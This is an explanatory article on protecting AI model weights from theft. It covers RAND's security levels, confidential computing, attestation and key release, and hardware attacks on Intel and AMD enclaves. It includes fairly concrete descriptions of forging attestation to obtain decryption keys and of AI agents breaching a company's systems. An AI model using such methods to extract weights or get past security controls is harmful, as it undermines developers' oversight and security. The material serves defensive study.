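# Confidential computing and hardened data center enclosures as protection for AI model weights

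## What is being protected, and from whom?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which together hold its abilities. For a frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its day, they fill a file of terabytes. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without its developer's consent. Confidential computing and physically hardened enclosures are two ways to prevent this copying. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor using them. A hardened enclosure is a rack, room or whole building that keeps people and their instruments away from the machines and contains the machines' stray signals. Some companies build these enclosures in a factory and ship them to the site.

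Much of this field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

### Why the file is enough

Training is the expensive part of making a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model needs the computing power, training data and know-how to train it. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers the weights fit into) and enough computing power for inference (running the trained model to produce answers).

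Neither the hardware nor the architecture is much of an obstacle to a thief. Terabytes of weights need a set of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do most of a model's arithmetic) to hold them, but a thief can rent these. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many engineers have to know the architecture, and one of them could memorize it and take it with them. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

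A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy of the weights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest grade of protection, adds in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training developers put in before release.

Using a model without permission is less serious than having its weights, because an operator can cut off access to a model it runs but not to a copied file. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). They came in through an outside contractor and worked out the model's web address from the way Anthropic formats its URLs,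 according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. They reportedly gained the use of a model running on someone else's machines, which the operator can end by closing the route they used.

The size of the weights file helps defenders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out unnoticed is hard. A trillion weights at two bytes each make two terabytes, which take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, or more than 18 days if hardware limits the connection to ten megabits per second. Size helps only where somebody limits or watches the traffic, though, and it doesn't stop a person who can walk out with a drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold several terabytes.

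A second reason for optimism, according to RAND, is that few of the people who work with a model need unrestricted access to its weights. Most just need its answers, so a developer can keep the weights in a few places behind software that returns only those answers.

### Stored, in transit, in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: stored on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two. A developer encrypts the file before writing it to disk and encrypts the connection before sending it, so a thief who takes the disk or taps the cable gets unreadable data.

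The third state is the hardest to protect. To put a model into service, a server reads the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators' memory. For every token of an answer, the accelerators multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's text. Multiplying weights scrambled by ordinary encryption would yield nonsense, so the chips need the readable values. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted numbers, but these require far too much extra computation for a model of this size. The weights of a popular model therefore stay in readable form around the clock, for months, on every machine that serves it. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read them, and so can malicious software that has gained administrator privileges.

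Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the work in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the hardware blocks the operating system and administrators from accessing.

RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the service offered to the public, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own equipment. In on-premises deployment, the developer controls neither the building nor the administrator accounts.

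### RAND's attacker classes and Security Levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill and infrastructure behind them. It also defines five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the attack class with the same number.

RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with it against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then assigned the safeguards against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. The experts rated eight methods as probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for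 criminals may have no defense against those eight.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Example of an attacker | Some safeguards for weights that start here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | A hobbyist hacker trying the same trick on thousands of targets | Best-effort encryption of the stored file; a cloud provider's normal building security |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts (OC2) | A professional hacker working alone, with moderate effort | Keys in a key management system; encryption in transit; guarded data centers |
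| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A disgruntled employee | Software interfaces that make copying hard; searches of the premises for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | A state-sponsored hacking group | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate; shielding against the simplest eavesdropping on emissions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | An intelligence agency on one of its government's few most important missions | A completely isolated network; stronger defenses against leaking signals; supervision of everyone who enters |

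Protection for each of the three states of data begins at a different security level. Encryption of stored weights starts at SL1, encryption in transit at SL2, and protection in use at SL4. Every level includes physical security, but measures that require a specially built enclosure belong mainly to SL4 and SL5. At SL4, RAND bars electronic devices from the area around the weights and wants critical safeguards in hardware, because it no longer considers software and general-purpose machines trustworthy against a state. At SL5, it asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence. The number of independent layers of defense also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

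RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop anybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND also considered SL5 unattainable at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

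Companies do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart's personal guess in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. That guess is now a year and a half old.

A security level is set by the weakest defense across all routes of attack. RAND warns that spending more on defenses against malicious code "does not compensate for gaps" in defenses against physical access or bribery. A forgotten second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server undoes the protection of the first. Even a perfect data center enclosure does not stop someone who steals the password to an ordinary administrator account, and a trusted execution environment does not protect a copy of the weights left outside it.

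### Keys, algorithms and conversations

Weights are one asset among several, and what protects them may do little for the rest.

Once a developer has encrypted the weights, a thief needs both the encrypted file and its decryption key. The developer can then concentrate on guarding the key instead of terabytes of weights, but a key is commonly only 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so it lacks the protection that the weights get from their size. Much of the security therefore depends on key release, the rules for which machine may receive the key and what it must first prove about itself.

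Algorithms are harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, applies the same five-step scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the most compact. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A thief can use stolen weights the same day, while using a stolen training method takes chips, data and engineers, but the method can be applied to one generation of models after another. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good set of secrets can be worth years of work. An enclosure around a data center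 does little to protect these secrets, because most of the people who know them work elsewhere.

Inputs and outputs, meaning what users send to a model and what it returns, also need protection. They belong partly to customers, who may care about them far more than about the weights. In November 2026 the software company Notion warned its customers that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces by breaking into Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran models for Notion (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Outputs also matter to the developer, because a competitor can train a model on them to copy the original's abilities, a practice called distillation.

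### The thieves, and what they have taken

RAND's classes rank attackers by strength. For choosing a defense it matters just as much where an attacker starts from.

A remote intruder gets in over the network, through software flaws or stolen passwords. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they went through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access, said that the agents never reached weights or source code, and accused Cathedral of overstating the danger. The case is a poor test of how well Anthropic guards its weights, since the agents did not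 get near them. It is better evidence of how well Anthropic guards its algorithms, which people discuss in such messages and meetings.

Insiders already have badges and logins. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that the device was plugged into the back of a television, according to the complaint. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If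 the charge is true, the device was meant to record conversations, and encrypting the weights would not have prevented that.

A cloud operator owns the machines that run other companies' models, and its staff have administrator access to those machines. Even if the operator is honest, attackers may get in through it. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026, and that in the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider hosting its research machines and used that access to reach them. Confidential computing is most clearly useful here, because it aims to remove the developer's need to trust the machine's owner.

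An on-premises customer has the machine in its own building and unlimited time with it. Both past leaks that RAND mentions began with people who had received the file legitimately. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts these as one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking permanently.

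Visitors with tools have less time but may not need much. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and a better-equipped visitor may measure a machine's power draw or radio emissions to work out the secrets it is processing. A supplier can tamper with equipment before it arrives. IAPS warns of backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems as well as in chips, and rates hardware tampering and signal leakage among the neglected threats to AI data centers.

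The nearest thing to a confirmed theft of weights since the Mistral leak is the first breach at Fireworks AI. The company found that it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese account of the company's notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), specifically lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. However, these were customers' partly trained models, and the attackers were criminals seeking money. According to the same account, they mainly wanted access credentials, which they could resell to people looking for free use of AI models.

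No frontier developer has publicly confirmed losing the weights of its own leading model in that time, but serious breaches can go undisclosed. IAPS points out that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

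## How does confidential computing protect weights while a model runs?

Confidential computing aims to let a model run on a cloud operator's or customer's machines without exposing the weights to their administrators. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The environment must be hardware-based because an administrator can disable or bypass a software-only barrier. It must be attested because the developer needs evidence of what a machine is running before sending it a key.

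*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a detailed design for running AI models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design assumes that an attacker already controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

### Memory the administrator cannot read

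Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, each a simulated computer with its own operating system, under a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) are server processor features that block this access for chosen machines, called confidential virtual machines.

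The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's private memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. Each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). An engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who copies the memory chips' contents or taps the wires leading to them should get only encrypted data, although researchers have found flaws in both companies' versions. NVIDIA's engineers recommend the newer AMD variant, SEV-SNP, which also protects against a host that tampers with the memory's contents.

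Network cards and disks cannot read the private memory either. To send data out, software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared staging area, where the device can pick it up.

Amazon's cloud offers Nitro Enclaves. Each is a stripped-down virtual machine that can communicate only with the machine that launched it, and it gets its attestation document from Amazon's hypervisor. TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, whereas a Nitro customer has to trust Amazon's. Amazon designed the Nitro System so that its staff have no way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon includes this guarantee in its service terms and that an outside firm, NCC Group, has reviewed it, but also that such guarantees are hard for outsiders to verify. Nitro therefore protects better against a rogue Amazon administrator than against Amazon itself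 or a government that could compel it.

### From encrypted file to running model

Before the weights leave the developer, software encrypts them with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management system, a service that performs operations with keys without handing them out. Engineers call this envelope encryption. The encrypted data key can travel with the weights, and the file can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes shipping the weights as an encrypted software container image, the format companies already use to distribute cloud applications. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it immediately, but may keep it in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the cipher later.

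When the receiving server starts up, it checks its software using secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot blocks any software that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of software for later inspection. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. The host then launches a confidential virtual machine, which repeats most of these checks for its own software.

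The confidential virtual machine and the GPU next need a secure channel, because the connection between them (PCIe, the standard link for plugging devices into a processor) passes through parts of the machine that the host controls. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU's driver and firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a number and both calculate the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees both numbers cannot work out the secret. The driver and firmware then use it to derive session keys for everything that crosses the link.

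Next, during attestation, the processor signs a statement of the confidential virtual machine's fingerprints, and the GPU signs one covering its own identity, firmware and settings. NVIDIA fuses a signing key into each GPU at the factory, and the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The key service needs both statements because a genuine processor paired with a compromised GPU would still leak the weights. A GPU running in developer mode, which leaves performance counters readable, fails attestation.

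NVIDIA has published some driver code but keeps the GPU's firmware closed, so buyers have to trust the company about much of the design. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the system from patents, public documents and intercepted messages. They found that NVIDIA had named one security processor on the chip as the source of the attestation report in a talk and a different one in its patents. They judged that the discrepancy didn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted area.

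NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the exchange that follows:

1. Software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the evidence to a key broker, which controls access to the data key.
2. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with a list of known-good fingerprints. That service can send parts of the evidence on to NVIDIA's or Intel's own verification service.
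3. If everything matches, the broker issues a token that the confidential virtual machine can exchange for the key.
4. The confidential virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

The host relays these messages, so the data key needs protection in transit. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed attestation document. The key management system encrypts the data key with that public key. Only the matching private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.

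The confidential virtual machine then decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and places them in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches and checks them, then decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key and a 96-bit number that increases with each message, so identical messages look different in transit. The receiver keeps its own count, so a recorded message will not decrypt if someone sends it again. Each message also carries a tag, calculated from its contents and the key, that exposes any alteration.

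The GPU can now do its multiplications on readable weights. While it does, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters and debugging port. It also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the server remotely, to basic information about the GPU's health.

Answers go back to the confidential virtual machine over the same encrypted link. If the user's software has checked the attestation itself, it can have the confidential virtual machine encrypt the answer so that only the user can read it. Otherwise the service provider handles the encryption and can read both the question and the answer. This choice affects the user's privacy more than it affects the weights.

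| Stage | Who holds the key | Who can see readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before encryption | Nobody needs one | Anyone with access to the developer's copy |
| In storage or transit | The key management system | Nobody with only the file |
| Boot and attestation | The key management system | Nobody on the server |
| Key release | The key management system and the confidential virtual machine | Nobody yet |
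| Loading | The confidential virtual machine holds the data key and shares session keys with the GPU | Software inside the confidential virtual machine |
| Computation | The confidential virtual machine and the GPU | Software inside the confidential virtual machine and on the GPU |
| Encrypted output | The confidential virtual machine, and either the user or the service provider | The same software; the output contains no weights |
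| Shutdown | The key management system; the server's temporary keys are gone | Nobody on the server |

Attestation shows what the server loaded. It usually happens once, at startup, though NVIDIA advises operators to repeat it regularly. It does not show that the approved software is free of bugs. If an attacker uses a flaw to take over the software inside the TEE, they get the weights even though the machine passed every check.

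### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key management system.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, and it may already support checking attestations from that provider's TEEs. But an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit the key service's policy to give themselves access, then decrypt the stored weights without using a TEE. The provider could also bypass the policy, which defeats the purpose of using a TEE to keep the provider out.

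If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, the provider doesn't control it. But the developer then has to build the service securely, connect it to the TEE over an outside network and write code that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that code could let a fake TEE obtain the key.

If the key service runs inside the TEE, the key never exists anywhere else. This is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they lose the key when they shut down. One workaround is to keep a TEE running all the time and store the key in its encrypted memory.

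Wherever the key service runs, the developer has to maintain the list of software allowed to receive the key. If engineers fix a flaw in approved software but forget to remove the old version from the list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights.

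### Extending the protection to accelerators

A TEE has to cover the accelerators as well as the processor, because the accelerators do most of the arithmetic. The design paper describes two ways to do this, native support and bridging.

With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE, with isolation, encryption and attestation. If a system uses only that TEE, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the processor passes along encrypted data it cannot read. If the system also uses a TEE on the processor, as NVIDIA's does, that TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The single-TEE design requires trusting less software, but the accelerator has to obtain the key and decrypt the weights without the processor's help.

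Bridging attaches an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. Hardware controls can ensure that only the TEE can access the accelerator, or engineers can treat a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, so anyone who taps the connection can read them. The paper calls this approach "not airtight", and it still requires memory protection on the accelerator and a way to disable its debugging features.

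#### NVIDIA's three generations

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. The Blackwell and then Rubin generations followed. The main change across them has been the number of GPUs that can work together without exposing data on the links between them.

| System | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs | GPU memory | Processor TEE |
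|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | None in use | Readable inside the chip package, behind hardware barriers | Intel TDX or AMD SEV |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Same as above | Intel TDX or AMD SEV |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected from the host | Intel TDX or AMD SEV |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected", according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's own Vera processor |

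Each H100 in the system Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them. Protection that covers only one GPU is therefore of little use for the largest models.

On Hopper, NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the company's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption to improve performance. To compensate, the mode assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches too. This keeps other customers off the links, but it does not stop someone from reading the traffic with a hardware probe. When several GPUs share a model, the traffic between them during inference is mostly intermediate results, but it can include weights.

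Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but software support came later than the hardware. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still limited each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell to one GPU. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms now includes the B200 in multi-GPU mode. Blackwell can also encrypt data directly on the link between the GPU and the processor, without the copying that bounce buffers require, if the processor and any switches on that link support it.

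Connections between servers are another problem. Large systems usually let network cards read GPU memory directly, bypassing the processor. The 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Data leaving the server therefore had to go through the confidential virtual machine, which could encrypt it first.

Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has since entered production.

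The documentation is less exact about memory. The H100 holds the weights in readable form in memory that is in the same package as the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, reading that memory directly would mean opening the package, with a high risk of destroying it. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption or only access control. The 2025 release notes specify memory encryption for only one product, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips are outside the package and so are easier to tap.

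In all the Hopper and Blackwell modes that use a confidential virtual machine, the GPU's protection depends on the processor's. The confidential virtual machine handles the readable weights before the GPU does, and it has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP therefore doesn't need to break the GPU. In Vera Rubin NVL72 the processor is NVIDIA's own, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes the company crediting that processor's security features with making a rack-wide TEE possible. A developer then has to trust fewer suppliers, but one flaw at NVIDIA could expose more of the system.

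In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer rent a whole server and manage its software without relying on the provider's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, its previous 72-GPU rack, and to eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make.

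#### Google, Amazon and AMD

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators, while Google and Amazon offer their TPU and Trainium accelerators mainly through their own clouds. VentureBeat called Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale system to offer confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them. If that is correct, none of these three companies had an equivalent in January 2026.

AMD's clearest contribution is SEV-SNP, which protects the CPU side of many NVIDIA systems. Amazon runs Trainium on Nitro servers, so its main safeguard there is Nitro's design, which keeps Amazon's staff out. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini on TPUs in a sealed environment meant to keep users' data private. StorageReview reports that Google has extended confidential computing to Gemini models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs for cloud customers.

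An outside developer that puts its weights on a TPU or Trainium would rely on evidence from the operator it wants to check, because the company that designed the chip also runs the machine. Better encryption would not solve this problem. With an NVIDIA GPU in another company's cloud, the chip's maker and the machine's operator are at least different companies.

### RAND's three conditions

Confidential computing does not by itself bring a system up to SL4, the level meant to stop state-sponsored hacking groups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize three conditions that RAND attaches to its use at SL4 and SL5:

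- The TEE has protections against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it uses the weights only as the work requires and does not leak them.

Current products only partly meet RAND's condition on physical security. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the processor link, but not sophisticated ones. The thieves that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are the most likely to have the equipment and patience for a sophisticated attack, especially if the machine is in a building they control. To meet RAND's condition in full, a developer has to add protection around the machine.

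Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the condition on keys effectively requires running the key service inside the TEE, which rules out the two easier places to run it. By that reading, a system that gets its key from an outside service falls short of SL4, even if the service keeps the key in specialized secure hardware and checks attestation perfectly.

To meet the condition on code, the developer has to show that the program was built from the source code that auditors read and that it matches the fingerprint in the attestation. The best method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Each party can then build the program and compare the result with the published version. Without this check, a compromised build machine could insert code that copies the weights out, and the source audit would not catch it.

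The program can be public. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. This loader needs few changes, so auditors don't have to start again with each new model. It should also include as little outside software as possible, since any library inside the TEE could have a bug that exposes the weights.

### Why a developer might lock itself out

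Training normally leaves a readable file of the weights on the developer's own storage, and a thief would rather steal that file than attack a TEE. If employees can read the file, so can somebody who bribes one of them or steals their password.

For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of keeping the weights secret even from the developer's own staff, starting with the first stage of training. One way is to train on heavily secured machines, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the readable copy. This leaves the weights exposed during training, which can last months. A more thorough way is to train inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave it, so that no person ever has a readable copy.

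Staff could still send the model questions and receive answers, and they could run approved programs that test or modify the weights inside the TEE. They would lose the freedom to open the weights file and experiment, which matters to researchers who study a model's internal workings. The developer would also need a backup plan for the key, because losing the only key means losing the model.

### A lab's model in a customer's building

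A hospital group might want to run an AI lab's proprietary model in its own data center so that patient records never leave. Using the lab's online service would protect the weights but give the lab the records. The hospital could keep the records in its data center by downloading a model with openly available weights, but then it couldn't use the lab's best model. NVIDIA's reference architecture, a blueprint that uses components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix, aims to protect both the model and the records.

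The lab delivers its model encrypted. The hospital's servers start a confidential virtual machine and send attestation evidence to the key-release service, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes. The model then runs in the hospital's building, but the hospital's administrators cannot read the weights. The lab cannot see the questions or answers.

Before the lab, as the model owner, releases the key, it can verify that the processor and GPUs are genuine, that their firmware is an approved version and that the expected software is running. It can also log every request for the key. Attestation covers the chips and their software, so the lab can verify little about the room and would not learn from attestation that somebody had removed the server's lid and attached a probe.

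The hospital, as the data owner, can check the same attestation before sending any records. It also decides which data goes in, where answers go and what the system may log. NVIDIA's design lets the lab keep its source code private, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties should be able to audit the code that handles their data. A correct fingerprint shows that the hospital has the approved program, but not whether that program sends records elsewhere. The hospital could ask for an independent audit. It also controls the building's network, so it can block every outside connection except the one to the key service.

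The operator, in this case the hospital's IT department or a contractor, worries instead that the program it is running, which it cannot inspect, might be malicious. It can attest its own hardware before starting anything and verify that the model runs in a separate virtual machine with no access to the rest of the system. NVIDIA's version uses Kata Containers, open-source software that gives each workload its own small virtual machine. The operator can also shut the model down at any time, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a service will keep running.

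The hospital depends on the key service because a server needs the key again each time it restarts. If the lab runs the service remotely, a broken connection or a commercial dispute could keep the model from starting. A local key service avoids that. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises platform with NVIDIA that holds keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and releases them only after checking attestation. But if the hospital's administrators can change the rules for releasing keys, the lab must again trust the people it wanted to keep out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee fails whenever anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service and is restricted only by software policies.

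## How has confidential computing been broken, and what does it leave unprotected?

Confidential computing fails if an attacker gets past the barrier around protected memory or forges the attestation that a developer checks before releasing a key. Since autumn 2025, researchers have done both on Intel and AMD server processors, some using cheap electronics and others using only software.

### Tapping the memory

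Three attacks from autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. All three exploit the fact that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text, as long as the encryption key stays the same. An eavesdropper can't decrypt that text directly but can learn from the repetitions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's older design for PCs. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

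The first attack, Battering RAM, comes from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer redirects memory addresses so the attacker can reach protected data. KU Leuven says the attack requires only limited physical access to the motherboard.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. It targets Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an Intel TEE older than TDX that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built their interposer from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. SGX still matters on newer servers because an SGX program signs TDX's attestation statements.

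TEE.fail extends the WireTap attack to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, which the latest TEEs use. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A server's administrator already controls the kernel.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's reply |
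|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, which can expose SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap | The server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | The server's memory slots and its operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

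Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so hobbyists can now afford attacks that once required a well-funded laboratory. A quick repair is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption engine in processors already sold. For Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer Xeons. That mode helps against an interposer that tampers with memory, but not against one that only reads memory traffic.

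None of the three attacks reads a GPU's memory, but none needs to, since the readable weights pass through the processor's memory first.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than an opened server

An attacker who taps a server gets only what that server is processing, so stealing a model this way requires reaching a machine that is running it. A stolen attestation key removes that requirement. The attacker can buy a server of an approved type, extract its key at home, and sign statements claiming that an ordinary machine is a genuine TEE. The WireTap researchers said their attack "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

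If the developer's key service accepts the forged statement, it encrypts the data key for the fake TEE and sends it. The attacker then decrypts the weights on an unprotected machine. Guards around the developer's own servers don't prevent this, because the attacker never goes near them. The attacker can also try the same attestation key on other developers whose key services trust that type of processor.

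The attacker also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to send the key service a request that it will answer. A dishonest on-premises customer has both, and an intruder who has taken over the developer's cloud account may have them too.

Checking the GPU as well does not necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX statement to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running the work without TEE protection. The Intel machine that supplied their key had a fully up-to-date security status, so a developer who required the latest patches would have seen nothing wrong.

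### Tying a key to a known machine

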